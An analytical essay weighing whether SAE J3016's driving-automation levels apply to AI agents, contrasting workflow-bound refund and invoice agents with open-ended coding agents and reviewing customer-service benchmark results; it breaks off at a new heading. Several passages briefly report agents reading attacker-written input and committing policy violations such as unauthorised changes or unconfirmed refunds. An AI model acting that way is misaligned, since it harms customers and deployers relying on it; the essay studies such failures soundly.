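# Whether the differences between driving automation and AI agents are overstated

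## What SAE J3016 classifies and how it was applied to AI agents

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), better known as J3016, defines six levels of driving automation according to how a person and a car's computer share the work of driving. At Level 0 the person does all of it, and at Level 5 the computer can drive wherever a person could. SAE International is an association of engineers in the aerospace, car and commercial-vehicle industries.

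AI agents are software systems that use a language model to carry out tasks by operating other software. Since 2025, researchers and companies have graded them on scales modeled on the SAE levels. Critics of the comparison list ways software work differs from driving. Others reply that these critics overstate the gap by comparing one narrow driving function with an agent that will attempt anything, when many agents in use do a single job with a fixed set of tools. They add that driverless taxi fleets already rely on remote staff who help only when a car needs them, which is roughly how a company might staff an agent. Judging this reply requires knowing what SAE International classifies, which is narrower than the popular version of the levels suggests.

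### The driving task

SAE International starts from the dynamic driving task, the real-time work of operating a vehicle in traffic. It has six parts: steering; speeding up and slowing down; watching the surroundings, which means detecting and classifying objects and events and preparing to react; carrying out the reaction; planning manoeuvres; and making the vehicle noticeable with lights, horn and signals. Watching and reacting are together called object and event detection and response. They are worth separating from steering and braking because a system can be very good at holding a lane and still fail to recognise a ladder lying in it.

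Driving as a whole is wider than this. Following a 1985 paper by J. A. Michon on models of driver behaviour, SAE International divides it into three layers:

- The operational layer is the split-second work that a practised driver hardly notices, such as small corrections to the steering.
- The tactical layer is the handling of the vehicle among other traffic: when to overtake, when to change lanes, how fast to go.
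- The strategic layer is the planning of the trip, meaning whether to go, when, where and by which route.

The dynamic driving task includes the operational and tactical layers of driving but not the strategic one. A car that crosses a city without help has performed the whole task, even though someone else chose the destination. SAE International acknowledges that a taxi or delivery fleet may automate its route planning, timing and choice of destinations, but only in line with purposes the fleet's dispatcher has set.

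To count as driving automation, a system also has to perform its part of the driving task on a sustained basis, both during and between events on the road. Automatic emergency braking does not count because it acts only briefly and does not change the driver's role. Conventional cruise control does not count either, because it holds a set speed without responding to the car in front.

### The six levels

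Understanding the levels requires four more terms. The operational design domain is the set of conditions under which a feature is designed to work, such as certain roads, speeds, weather or hours of the day. Fallback is the response by a person or the system when the system fails or leaves that domain. A minimal risk condition is the stable, stopped state that the person or system brings the vehicle to when a trip cannot or should not continue. Remote assistance is information or advice that a distant person gives a driverless vehicle when it meets a situation it cannot manage, while the vehicle continues to drive itself.

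| Level | Name | Who controls steering and speed | Who watches the road and responds | Who performs the fallback | Operational design domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Driver and system (the system does one of the two) | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
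| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System | System | Fallback-ready user | Limited |
| 4 | High driving automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | Full driving automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a distance from the car ahead, is a Level 1 feature because it controls speed while the driver steers. A Level 2 system controls both speed and steering, but the driver must still watch the road. General Motors' Super Cruise is Level 2 even though it is designed for hands-free driving. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the J3016 committee, explained in a 2021 interview with SAE International that Super Cruise does not do all of the detecting and responding, so the driver must be ready to take over with or without notice, and a camera checks that the driver is paying attention.

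Level 3 is the first level at which the person may stop supervising. A Level 3 traffic-jam feature, for example, performs the entire dynamic driving task on a congested motorway. The person in the driver's seat becomes a fallback-ready user, who must take over when the system issues a request to intervene. The system must keep driving for at least several seconds after the request. Some Level 3 features can sometimes manage their own fallback, for instance by pulling on to the shoulder where the road has one, but they remain at Level 3 because they cannot do so every time it is needed.

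At Level 4, nobody in the vehicle has to be ready to take over. A driverless taxi that works only within a marked-off part of a city must deal with its own failures and reach a minimal risk condition without help. Level 5 removes the limits on the domain, so the system can operate anywhere in its region of the world where a typically skilled driver reasonably could. A flood or a white-out may still stop it, as it would stop a human driver.

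### What carries a level, and what a level means

SAE J3016 assigns levels to driving automation features rather than to cars. A feature is one function of a driving system, at one level and within one set of conditions. SAE International gives the example of a car with adaptive cruise control at Level 1, highway assistance at Level 2, a traffic-jam feature at Level 3 and automated valet parking at Level 4, all of which may run on much the same hardware and software. The car's level at any moment is that of whichever feature is switched on.

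The manufacturer assigns the level, which records the roles it designed for the person and the system, not how well either one drives. SAE International holds that no practical set of tests would let an outsider determine the level. Someone who falls asleep at the wheel while a Level 3 system is driving is still the fallback-ready user, even though they are failing in that role. A Level 4 prototype with a test driver aboard is still Level 4, because the test driver is there for the testing and is not part of the finished design.

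SAE International warns against reading Level 4 as better than Level 3, and it rules out fractional levels such as 2.5. When the interviewers raised "Level 2-Plus", a label that some suppliers had begun to use, Wendling said, "There are no in-betweens!" She also described J3016 as a convention that could have been different, and defended it as comprehensive and coherent. The standard imposes no requirements. If a feature is Level 3 rather than Level 4 because a remote person sometimes performs its fallback, that alone does not show that it is unsafe.

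The J3016 committee avoided the word "autonomous", partly because it hides whether a vehicle depends on communication with the outside, and partly because even the most advanced driving systems follow algorithms and obey their users' commands. A scale of agent autonomy modelled on J3016 is therefore based on a term that the committee chose not to use.

### Editions and current status

SAE International first issued J3016 in January 2014. The committee took most of its levels from Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute, which had published a report in 2013 on the legal consequences of vehicle automation. It added Level 5 and supporting terms, including "dynamic driving task" and "minimal risk condition". The first edition used the term "driving mode" where later editions use "operational design domain". SAE revised J3016 in September 2016, June 2018 and April 2021.

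*SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (Eley, King and colleagues, 2024) describes how the standard began as common terminology for engineers, expanded to recognise the human roles in driving automation, and in its later versions included fleet operations and remote assistance centres. This matters for the comparison with agents because the popular picture of the levels, in which one driver sits in one car ready to take the wheel, fits the early editions better than the current one.

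SAE developed the 2021 edition jointly with ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, which publishes a technically equivalent text as ISO/SAE PAS 22736. Wendling described distinguishing remote driving, where a distant person operates the vehicle in real time, from remote assistance as one of the hardest issues the joint group had to settle.

A replacement for the April 2021 text is being prepared, but the standards catalogues showed none in print as of September 2026. The catalogue entry for ISO's version, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, gives its stage as "to be revised", with a completion date of 30 October 2025. DIN, the German standards institute, lists a successor under the same title, dated August 2023, with the planned number ISO/SAE CD TS 22736 (CD means committee draft). In September 2026 the British Standards Institution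 still listed ISO's 2021 text as current and under review. The April 2021 definitions are therefore the ones to test agents against, though some may change soon.

### AI agents

The term "AI agent" has no settled definition. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, point out that researchers have used "agent" in conflicting ways since the word entered computer science in the 1970s, and that the companies now building agents disagree too. OpenAI emphasises that an agent completes tasks independently on a person's behalf, while Anthropic emphasises that the language model directs its own steps and tool use. The term may refer to a program that calls a tool, one that pursues a goal over many steps, or one that adapts its behaviour over time.

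For a comparison with driving, it is enough to define an AI agent as a system built on a language model that takes actions with software tools to reach a goal. A chatbot that only explains a shop's returns policy is not an agent in this sense because it takes no such actions, but one that looks up the order and refunds the customer is.

Lassiter and Bent grade how agent-like a system is on five dimensions: interaction with an environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and consistency over time. An SAE-style level would cover little beyond autonomy, and within autonomy only the division of work between person and system. Describing that division would still be useful. Lassiter and Bent cite a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which people using agents were unsure what the agents could do and what their own role was, and some misunderstood when they had to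 take over. Carmakers faced much the same confusion, and clarifying the driver's role is the first purpose SAE International gives for its levels.

Agents differ greatly in how much their surroundings constrain them. A workflow-bound agent runs one defined process with a fixed set of tools and permitted actions. For example, an online shop's returns agent might read the order, check the date against the returns policy, refund up to a certain sum and pass every other case to staff. An open-ended agent accepts arbitrary goals and has broad access to software. A general coding agent is an example if its user lets it read and change files, run commands, install packages and search the web. The same language model can be used in both kinds of agent, much as one set of sensors and computers can serve several driving features.

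The two agents also differ in how they relate to the three layers of driving. The shop's staff set the returns agent's steps in advance, whereas the coding agent's user gives it a goal and leaves it to work out the steps. Working out the steps is like choosing a route, which SAE International places in the strategic layer, outside the dynamic driving task. On this reading, much of what makes a coding agent useful is work that the driving levels were never meant to grade.

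The scales that academic researchers and companies have published since 2025 mostly keep the numbered steps and put a user in the driver's place, with a part that shrinks from doing the work to looking on. Critics of the borrowing raise seven differences between driving and the work of agents:

1. A driving error does physical harm at one place on the road, whereas an agent's error can spread through every piece of software connected to it.
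2. Most road users have no wish to fool a car, whereas an agent reads web pages, messages and files that an attacker may have written to mislead it.
3. A car that leaves its lane does so in plain view, whereas a wrong entry in a database can go unnoticed for months.
4. A car with a person at the wheel has one driver, whereas an agent involves a developer, a deployer (the organisation that sets it up and puts it to work), a user and often outsiders whose data or money it handles.
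5. A Level 3 user sits ready to take over within seconds, whereas the person supervising an agent may look at its work hours after it has finished.
6. Drivers must pass a test for a licence, whereas agents and the people in charge of them face no shared standard.
7. J3016 assigns levels to a single feature with stated limits, whereas scales for agents often assign them to a general-purpose system that can take on almost any task.

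## The argument that the differences are overstated

People who think the critics exaggerate the gap between cars and agents can put their case in five steps:

1. SAE International classifies the driving feature in use, within the conditions its maker designed it for. It does not classify the car or the car's general ability.
2. Many AI agents in use carry out one workflow with a fixed set of tools.
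3. Most of the differences on the critics' list come from comparing a bounded driving feature with an open-ended agent.
4. Driverless fleets already rely on people who help on call and after some delay, much as a company's staff would help an agent.
5. The concepts in J3016 therefore apply to workflow-bound agents.

The claim about how SAE International classifies driving automation is well supported. The claim about the source of the differences is false as worded, but a weaker version is defensible.

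### Advocates and critics

None of the writers below defends all five steps, and those who borrow most freely from driving seldom limit themselves to narrow agents. According to Lassiter and Bent, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted the SAE taxonomy to agents in 2025. Reavis (2026), in *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI*, sketches six levels for agents that deliberately echo J3016. Jim Reavis, who heads the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, offers the scale for discussion, not as a finished proposal. He admires J3016 for giving regulators, manufacturers and insurers a shared vocabulary. A 2024 paper on liability, *Levels of Autonomy*, uses Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 as a case study to work out who is responsible when an agent does harm. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes an operational design domain for AI systems in general,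 on the ground that most audits examine a system's general properties and ignore the conditions of its use.

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, comes closest to drawing the same line as the five-step argument. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that call-centre work suits early automation because each task resembles the last and the worker deals only with a database and a caller. He expected AI to handle about 80% of the volume and pass the other 20% to people, who would also supervise teams of five AIs. But he had no first-hand knowledge of call centres, and he thought some companies might replace staff and then rehire them.

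Karpathy was much less encouraging about software engineering in general. He said that driving is one job among thousands and that software has "more surface area", which makes it in some ways the harder problem. He was comparing how long each would take to automate, not how to classify them, so his remarks offer the argument at most partial support.

A VentureBeat article by Sean Falconer, who works for the software company Confluent, has material for both sides. He asks what the operational design domain of a digital agent could be when its "road" is the entire internet, and calls this one of the biggest unsolved problems. But his concern is with open-ended agents. He says the most reliable agents, for now, have a limited set of tools, data sources and actions, and he recommends building those instead.

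The software blogger tonyh2021 rejects this argument most plainly in *AI Code Is Self-Driving?* (2026), accepting that the SAE levels can be mapped onto coding but arguing that the risks differ in kind, because mistakes accumulate in code but not in driving.

### The airport shuttle

J3016 grades features, not cars. The argument depends on its section on the operational design domain, where SAE International separates how a person and a system divide the work from the conditions under which they divide it. Adaptive cruise control might work only at high speed, only at low speed or at any speed, and it would be Level 1 each time. For simplicity, the committee combined both questions in one set of levels. An accurate description of a feature at Levels 1 to 4 must therefore give both its level and its domain, which the committee calls a usage specification.

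A higher level of driving automation is not always harder to build. Driverless airport shuttles have run on enclosed courses for decades, and SAE International describes them as Level 4. Their route never changes, barriers keep everyone else out, and the course protects them from weather and outside events. A Level 3 feature that drives on open roads, in mixed traffic and rain, is much harder to build.

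People who use the shuttle example tend to overlook that J3016 would not cover many people movers. SAE International limits J3016 to publicly accessible roads, and its definition of a vehicle excludes anything that runs only on rails. The example illustrates the reasoning well enough, but it is a poor precedent for extending J3016 to things that are not road vehicles.

By the same reasoning, a returns agent that settles every permitted case by itself is like the shuttle, with a high level of autonomy in an easy domain. A coding agent whose user approves each change would have a lower level, although it can do far more. Some published scales don't separate autonomy from capability in this way. Lassiter and Bent describe a 2023 scale by Morris and colleagues that runs from AI as a tool to AI as a fully autonomous agent, with the higher levels reached as general capability grows. The shuttle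 doesn't fit on such a scale because it has a high level of autonomy but limited capability. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) is closer to J3016, since it treats autonomy as a choice a developer can make separately from what the agent can do and where it works.

Even among cars, a buyer learns little from the automation level alone. *A new Taxonomy for Automated Driving* (2024) points out that one Level 4 vehicle may be able to drive at night while another cannot, and that a one-off research car may cover a whole city using a safety concept that could not be extended to a wider market. It adds a separate scale for readiness.

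Several critics think the levels mislead people about cars too, though for different reasons. The Next Web's *SAE's vehicle automation classification system is bunk* objects that carmakers and the press present the levels as a race, which SAE International did not intend. Jalopnik's *Lots Of People Seem To Completely Misunderstand The Autonomy Levels* corrects people who treat the levels as a measure of driving skill. Both complaints concern people who ignore the domain and the design, and they support the argument more than they weaken it.

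Other critics object to the levels themselves. The magazine *Technology and Society* blames them for consumers' confusion about whether they can already buy a self-driving car. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) calls one-dimensional thinking about autonomy "persistent, but still misleading", and proposes grading human control and automation separately so that a design can score high on both. *From driving automation systems to autonomous vehicles* (2021) acknowledges reasonable criticism of the levels but considers them a solid basis to improve and adapt. This dispute has limited bearing on agents, because anyone applying the framework to them can drop the level numbers and keep the domain, the fallback and the division of roles.

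### What counts as a feature of an agent

One language model can run both a returns agent and a coding agent, just as one driving system can deliver several features, so this alone does not rule out the comparison. It is harder to say whether an agent has anything as stable as a feature.

A car's manufacturer sets both the domain and the level, based on what it learned in design, development and testing. The limits generally reflect what the technology can do, but may also reflect business reasons. According to SAE International, Level 3 and Level 4 features also enforce their own limits, so a motorway feature will not switch on in a side street.

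An agent's limits come mostly from its set-up. The underlying model could attempt almost any task with text or software, but a shop's returns agent handles only returns because somebody wrote its instructions and connected a few tools. In minutes, the shop could connect another tool that changes a customer's delivery address, and the agent could then send goods to a thief. Any description the shop had written of the agent's domain would be out of date.

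It is also unclear who should take the manufacturer's role. The model's developer knows how the model behaves but not the shop's returns policy, and the reverse is true of the shop. If the developer replaces the model with a newer version, the agent's behavior may change even though the shop has changed nothing. Carmakers update their software too, but the company that sends the update is usually the one that assigned the car's automation level.

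An advocate can answer this by strictly defining a feature as one version of a model doing one job with stated instructions, tools, permissions and data sources. Changing any of these creates a new feature that needs a new description. Under that definition, "feature" refers to something stable, but only while the deployer leaves the agent unchanged or keeps careful records. A company that adjusts its agents every week would have to write new descriptions just as often.

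An agent's limits must also be enforced by software, Reavis argues, because a policy confining it to test systems does not keep it out of live ones if it has working access to them. This enforcement is the closest equivalent to a car whose automation will not engage outside its domain. The requirement excludes agents whose only limit is a sentence in their instructions.

Reavis leaves open whether an agent should have one level or several, since it might deserve Level 3 for some actions and Level 1 for others. For cars, SAE International assigns one level to each feature, and the driver uses different features one after another. This is harder to apply to agents because, within a single case, a returns agent may look up an order without asking anyone and then wait for a person to approve the refund. Giving each tool its own level would produce a list that few people would read, and giving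 the model one level would repeat the mistake of grading the whole car instead of its features. The workflow seems the most sensible unit because the deployer designs it, it has a beginning and an end, and somebody is responsible for it.

*Unsafe At Any Level* (2020) criticizes the American road-safety regulator's use of SAE's levels of driving automation. It argues that two of SAE's stipulations, including the one that manufacturers assign levels according to design intent instead of measuring them, leave drivers with more vehicle states to monitor and less certainty about them. Staff who deal with an AI agent whose tools have recently changed have the same problem, and they have no dashboard light to help them.

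### How many agents keep to one workflow

*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) makes much the same distinction between workflow-bound and open-ended agents, calling them domain-specific and general-purpose. It classes the command-line agents Claude Code and OpenClaw as general-purpose because they edit files, run commands and use the internet.

Nobody in this debate offers a count of how many agents fall on each side. Falconer's preference for bounded agents is an opinion from a company that sells business software. TechTarget reports that OpenAI's clearest success story for Operator, an early general agent, was fetching receipts. The agent opened OpenAI's customer-support software, found that someone needed an invoice, went to the payment service and clicked the button to send it.

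The receipts example is weaker than it looks. Operator did one narrow job there, but it was a general agent, and unless OpenAI restricted the account, it could have clicked other buttons on the payment service's page. The argument requires agents whose tools and permissions stop them from leaving the workflow. Some of the "many" narrow agents in use are probably general agents with a narrow assignment, and the shuttle comparison does not cover those, because a shuttle cannot leave its route.

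Revenue also suggests that workflow-bound agents may not be typical. Patel observed in the same interview that, apart from ordinary chat, coding dominated the revenue AI companies earned by selling access to their models. He gave no figures, and the observation is a year old. If he was right, open-ended agents could account for most of the paid use even if narrow ones are numerous. It could still be true that many agents are workflow-bound, but showing that the typical agent is would require a survey.

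### Where the seven differences come from

The claim that most differences come from an unfair comparison can be tested, because the critics list only a few differences. Each could come from the breadth of the agent's task, from the software medium (in which case a narrow agent would have it too), or from a misreading of J3016.

| Difference | Source | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| An agent's error spreads through connected software | Breadth of task | An agent can directly damage only what its tools reach, and a returns agent's tools reach little. |
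| Attackers may write what the agent reads | Software medium | Even a returns agent has to read messages from customers, some of whom want money the shop does not owe them. |
| Errors can go unnoticed for months | Software medium | A wrong refund leaves no wreck by the roadside, however narrow the agent's job. |
| An agent involves many parties, a car only a driver | Misreading of J3016 | SAE International also defines passengers, fleet dispatchers and remote assistants, and gives the manufacturer a part. |
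| The person supervising an agent may look hours later, not within seconds | Misreading of J3016 | Only Level 3 relies on a person who waits for a request to take over, and Level 4 needs nobody to respond. |
| Drivers need a licence, agents and their supervisors do not | Misreading of J3016 | Licences come from traffic law, and J3016 imposes no requirements. |
| Scales for agents grade general-purpose systems | Breadth of task | The mismatch disappears if the scale grades one workflow. |

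Breadth accounts for two of the seven differences, so it does not explain most of them. Three others also lose much of their force, but because they rest on a misreading and would be weak objections even against an open-ended agent. Narrowing the task reduces the remaining two, hostile inputs and silent errors, but does not remove them.

Some of these placements are debatable. The spread of errors is partly due to the medium, because one faulty instruction can cause mistakes in thousands of cases before anyone looks. Patel and Karpathy touched on this when discussing how rarely human drivers make mistakes, which Patel put at about once in 400,000 miles, or seven years. A coding agent that made one mistake in the same amount of work would make it much sooner, because it works without stopping. So would a busy returns agent or a large taxi fleet.

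Some differences remain even after the misreadings are corrected. SAE International's J3016 lists many roles, but it describes them as technical and not legal, so it doesn't help a customer whose money was sent to the wrong place. J3016 also has no role for someone who checks a trip after it is over.

The list omits the build-up of mistakes that tonyh2021 describes, which probably belongs on it. A driving error that causes no crash does not affect the next trip, because the car perceives the road afresh. A bad design in a program stays there, other parts come to depend on it, and the next round of automated editing starts from the damaged version. Version control lets a programmer undo a change, but undoing an old one can take more work than rewriting the code.

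This is a strong point about coding agents, but it applies to narrow agents only to the extent that they write to records they will later read. A returns agent that only issues refunds records little that it will use later. If it also flags customers as suspected cheats, it will encounter its own errors when those customers come back. The agent's breadth therefore matters, but less than what it can write to.

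### Help on call

SAE International's J3016 defines remote assistance as help prompted by an event on the road, so the people who provide it are on call. In one of its examples, a driverless vehicle stops for an object that looks too big to drive over, and a remote worker sees through the cameras that it is an empty bag and tells the vehicle to proceed. Karpathy took such staff as a sign that robotaxi companies had moved the person out of sight instead of removing them. He also said he did not know the specifics of Waymo, the company he was discussing, so his remark is weak evidence of how fleets work.

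In SAE's example of remote assistance, the vehicle has stopped in its lane and needs an answer before it can finish its trip. This resembles a returns agent that holds a difficult case until a colleague replies, although the colleague can take longer because a waiting customer is not blocking traffic. It does not resemble a manager reviewing last week's refunds. Remote assistance begins when the vehicle meets something it cannot handle, but an agent that has not detected its own mistake will not request help.

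Karpathy's call centre differs from remote assistance in driving in a second way. The staff who take the 20% of calls that the AI passes on finish those calls themselves, while a remote assistant only advises. The staff are therefore closer to remote drivers, and SAE International does not count remote driving as automation. The driving precedent supports handoffs in which staff answer a question and the agent completes the case, but many companies may prefer to have staff finish the case themselves.

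### From the premises to the conclusion

Even if every premise is repaired, the premises only answer objections to using driving-automation concepts for agents and do not show that the concepts apply. An operational design domain is useful for an agent only if the deployer can write down the operating conditions and software can detect when a case falls outside them. Fallback requires a state in which the agent can stop without leaving harm behind. A division of roles requires a person with the time and access to do their assigned job. A returns agent could meet one of these requirements and fail another, so the argument supports testing the concepts one at a time but not adopting J3016 as a whole.

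The argument also excludes open-ended agents from the start, which is a large concession if Patel was right about where the revenue comes from. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* avoids that concession by proposing to describe operating conditions for general systems as well. That proposal may be worthwhile in its own right, but the airport shuttle doesn't support it, because the shuttle's domain is easy to describe as a result of the walls engineers built around it.

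## Customer-service and data-entry agents compared with a bounded driving feature

How closely an agent resembles the airport shuttle depends on what it reads, what it can do and how quickly people notice its mistakes. Two ordinary, hypothetical agents show how much this varies even among workflow-bound agents. One refunds customers of an online shop, and the other enters suppliers' invoices into a company's accounts.

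### The refund agent

The refund agent is the returns agent of the earlier examples, with its steps spelled out:

1. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken and asks for her money back.
2. The agent asks for any detail it lacks, such as the order number, and looks up the order.
3. It checks the order against the shop's written policy: the delivery date, the type of goods, and whether she has already returned something from this order.
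4. If the policy allows a refund, the agent states the amount, waits for her to agree and pays it to the card she used.
5. If the policy forbids a refund, the agent declines and explains why. It passes anything the policy leaves open to a member of staff.

Each step in customer service is easy on its own, but the way customers combine requests makes the job hard. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of agents that deal with customers under a written policy, includes a shopper who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can't do both, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both sums. The policy lets a customer return or exchange goods from a delivered order only once. The agent has to notice that this rules out doing both, calculate and report the two amounts ($54.04 for the return and $41.64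 for the exchange), and return only the bottle.

### The invoice agent

The invoice agent has no conversation to manage:

1. A supplier's invoice arrives by email as a PDF.
2. The agent reads the supplier's name, the invoice number, the date, the items, the tax and the total, and fills in the matching fields of a form.
3. It checks that the items add up to the total, that the supplier is on the company's list, and that the company ordered these goods.
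4. If everything matches, it posts the record to the accounts. A separate system pays the supplier later.
5. If something does not match, it leaves the invoice in a queue for a clerk.

### Comparison with a Level 4 feature

| | Level 4 driving feature | Refund agent | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task length | A trip of minutes or hours, with constant small corrections | A conversation of several turns and a few look-ups | One document and a handful of steps |
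| Input | Sensor readings of the road and whatever is on it | Free text from a customer who may be confused or lying | A document with much the same fields every time |
| Possible actions | Steering, braking, accelerating, signalling | Look up, refund, decline, pass to staff | Fill in, post, set aside |
| Feedback | Immediate, from the sensors | The customer's replies, which reveal some mistakes | Sums and matching orders, then nothing until someone reconciles the accounts |
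| Cost of an error | Injury or death | Lost money or a wronged customer | A wrong record, then perhaps a wrong payment |

The invoice agent is closer to the enclosed shuttle because the company can set up checks that work like the shuttle's barriers, such as refusing documents from unknown suppliers, requiring a matching order and keeping the posting of invoices separate from their payment. The refund agent is closer to a taxi on a city street. It has to deal with whatever a customer types, including a change of mind halfway through or a false story about a parcel that never came. Invoices can be fraudulent too, so the comparison with the shuttle holds only while the company keeps its checks in place.

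The invoice agent also benefits from having shorter jobs. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, a five-step job succeeds about 95% of the time and a twenty-step job only about 82%. A driving system makes far more decisions than either agent, but it can correct a slight drift in the lane a moment later. A customer-service agent that has sent money to the wrong card cannot correct the payment by continuing the conversation.

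The refund agent's mistakes tend to be noticed sooner than the data-entry agent's. A customer who receives too little will usually complain within a day, but a supplier paid twice may keep quiet, and the mistake can stay in the accounts until an auditor finds it. The shuttle's engineers never had to deal with hidden mistakes like this, because a shuttle that hits a wall stops, which makes the failure obvious.

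*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) provides a partial check on this placement by scoring agents from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions. Under its definitions, the refund agent would score 3 for action authority, because it carries out whole transactions, and 3 for blast radius (the scale of potential harm), because it deals with the public. An invoice agent that only posts records would score 2 for action authority, and probably 1 for reversibility as long as a clerk can cancel a record before anyone pays.

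The framework would put both the customer-service agent and the data-entry agent in the highest of its three risk tiers once the company let them work with no real-time oversight. The rubric gives any such agent a 3, and a single 3 is enough for the highest tier, so the overall result does not distinguish the two. SAE International does not link its driving automation levels to risk in this way.

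### Results on customer-service tasks

Yao and colleagues at Sierra, which sells customer-service agents, tested agents on refund-like work in a simulated shop and a simulated airline. A language model plays the customer from a hidden script. The agent is given the policy and a set of tools; in the shop, seven of the 15 tools can change records. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the one correct outcome and checks that the agent gave the customer the information she needed. GPT-4o, the best model tested in their June 2024 paper, succeeded on about 61% of the 115 shop tasks and 35% of the 50 airline tasks.

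Grading an agent by the final state of the database can miss policy violations. An agent that issues a refund without asking the customer to confirm has broken the policy, but it still passes because the database ends up the same as if it had asked.

Newer models do much better. Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026), in *J-tau*, translated the tests into Japanese, replaced American names, addresses and prices with Japanese ones, and ran each task three times. They also included a telecom domain, in which the customer has tools of her own and the agent has to talk her through using them. These are the percentages of tasks that six of the stronger models completed:

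| Model | Airline | Shop | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.7 | 84.5 | 99.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | 89.3 | 81.6 | 98.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.7 | 83.0 | 90.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.0 | 78.9 | 79.5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 83.3 | 85.1 | 96.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.3 | 77.5 | 84.5 |

The shop is the domain nearest to the refund agent, and even the best models failed about 15% of its tasks. The agents did not cause all of these failures. Yano and colleagues had a language model (GPT-5.6 Sol) attribute each of GLM-5.2's failures to a cause. GLM-5.2 failed 63 of its 342 runs in the shop, and the judge attributed 23 of those failures to the agent, 36 to the simulated customer and 4 to the test itself. By that count, the agent got about 7% of cases wrong, not 18%, though the split is approximate because a model made the judgments.

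Yano and colleagues also found two faults in the English original. About a tenth of the airline and shop tasks were invalid. Some, for example, never told the simulated customer which of several payment cards to use, so the agent could match the answer key only by luck. The scoring program also left out runs in which a model repeatedly returned an empty or garbled reply. Under those rules, a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, scored 93.3% on the airline tasks, but only 28.7% once Yano and colleagues counted such runs as failures. The large models' scores barely changed, but the original scoring would have badly misled anyone comparing cheap models for a support desk.

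Banking support is much harder. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in a simulated bank with 698 documents on products and procedures. An average task needs information from about 19 of them and more than nine tool calls. In one task, a customer who has lost her wallet asks the agent to freeze a card, but the card's rules and her recent transactions require the agent to cancel it instead. The best system in March 2026 completed 25.5% of the 97 tasks. Even when agents were given the right documents, the best score was only 39.7%, so finding the rules was not the only difficulty.

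The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis independently runs the *τ³-Banking Benchmark* on the same banking tasks. By 1 December 2026 the top score had reached 51.3%, so the leading model still failed nearly half the time at work that a bank would also call customer service.

The banking agent is a borderline case of a workflow-bound agent. It starts with 14 tools and can unlock 51 more by finding them in the documents, so its set of actions is not fixed, unlike the refund agent's. The number of rules and tools an agent has to find for itself seems a better guide to how narrow its work is than its job title. Job titles alone would suggest that these two agents are equally narrow, because both answer customers.

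### Succeeding on every run

A single success rate does not show how reliably an agent succeeds on the same task. To measure this, Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all *k* attempts at a task, averaged over the tasks. Programmers more often use pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. That measure suits code, where a programmer can run the tests and keep a version that works, but not customer service, where a shop cannot issue a refund several times and keep the best attempt.

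If every attempt has a 90% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of succeeding on all of them falls quickly:

- two out of two: 0.9² = 81%
- four out of four: 0.9⁴ = 66%
- eight out of eight: 0.9⁸ = 43%

If eight customers with the same broken kettle and the same rights each write to the refund agent, there is a 43% chance that all eight get the right answer.

To estimate pass^k, a tester runs a task *n* times, counts the *c* successes and divides the number of ways of choosing *k* successful runs by the number of ways of choosing any *k* runs:

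pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

If an agent succeeds on three runs out of four, its estimated pass^2 is 50%, because both runs succeed in three of the six possible pairs. The tester then averages the result over all tasks.

The 43% applies only if every task is equally hard. An agent that always succeeds on nine tasks and always fails on the tenth also has a 90% success rate, but its pass^8 is 90%. Real agents fall between these two extremes. GPT-4o's 61% success rate in the shop would have given a pass^8 of about 2% if all tasks had been equally hard for it. Its measured pass^8 was about 25%, so its failures must have clustered on certain tasks. A deployer can have staff handle a type of case that always fails, but has no way to pick out cases that fail at random.

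In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on every task. They used 26 verified airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 tasks from GAIA, which tests general assistants on browsing the web and working with files. They also reworded requests, injected errors into the tools and changed the format of the data. Most models handled tool errors well, but many gave different results when a request was reworded.

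Over 24 months, reliability improved much less than accuracy, rising moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the more structured airline tasks may make consistent behaviour easier, but note that the difficulty of the tests and the way they ran them could also explain the difference. This is some of the best evidence for treating workflow-bound and open-ended agents separately, but it comes from only two benchmarks.

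A deployer needs to know both an agent's accuracy and its consistency, because an agent can be consistent while failing most of its tasks. Rabanser and colleagues score consistency for each task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. On Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* leaderboard in March 2026, the most accurate agent completed 83.1% of tasks and scored 0.77 for consistency. An agent that completed only 32.1% scored 0.69, higher than the 0.65 scored by one that completed 80.8%.

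For a refund agent, the kind of mistake matters as much as the rate. Rabanser and colleagues had a language model check the airline conversations for four kinds of violation: unauthorised changes, wrong charges or refunds, missing identity checks, and giving in to customers who tried to get round the policy. Wrong charges or refunds were the most common violation for every model. Recent models broke the rules less often, and serious violations were rare.

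### Results on business software

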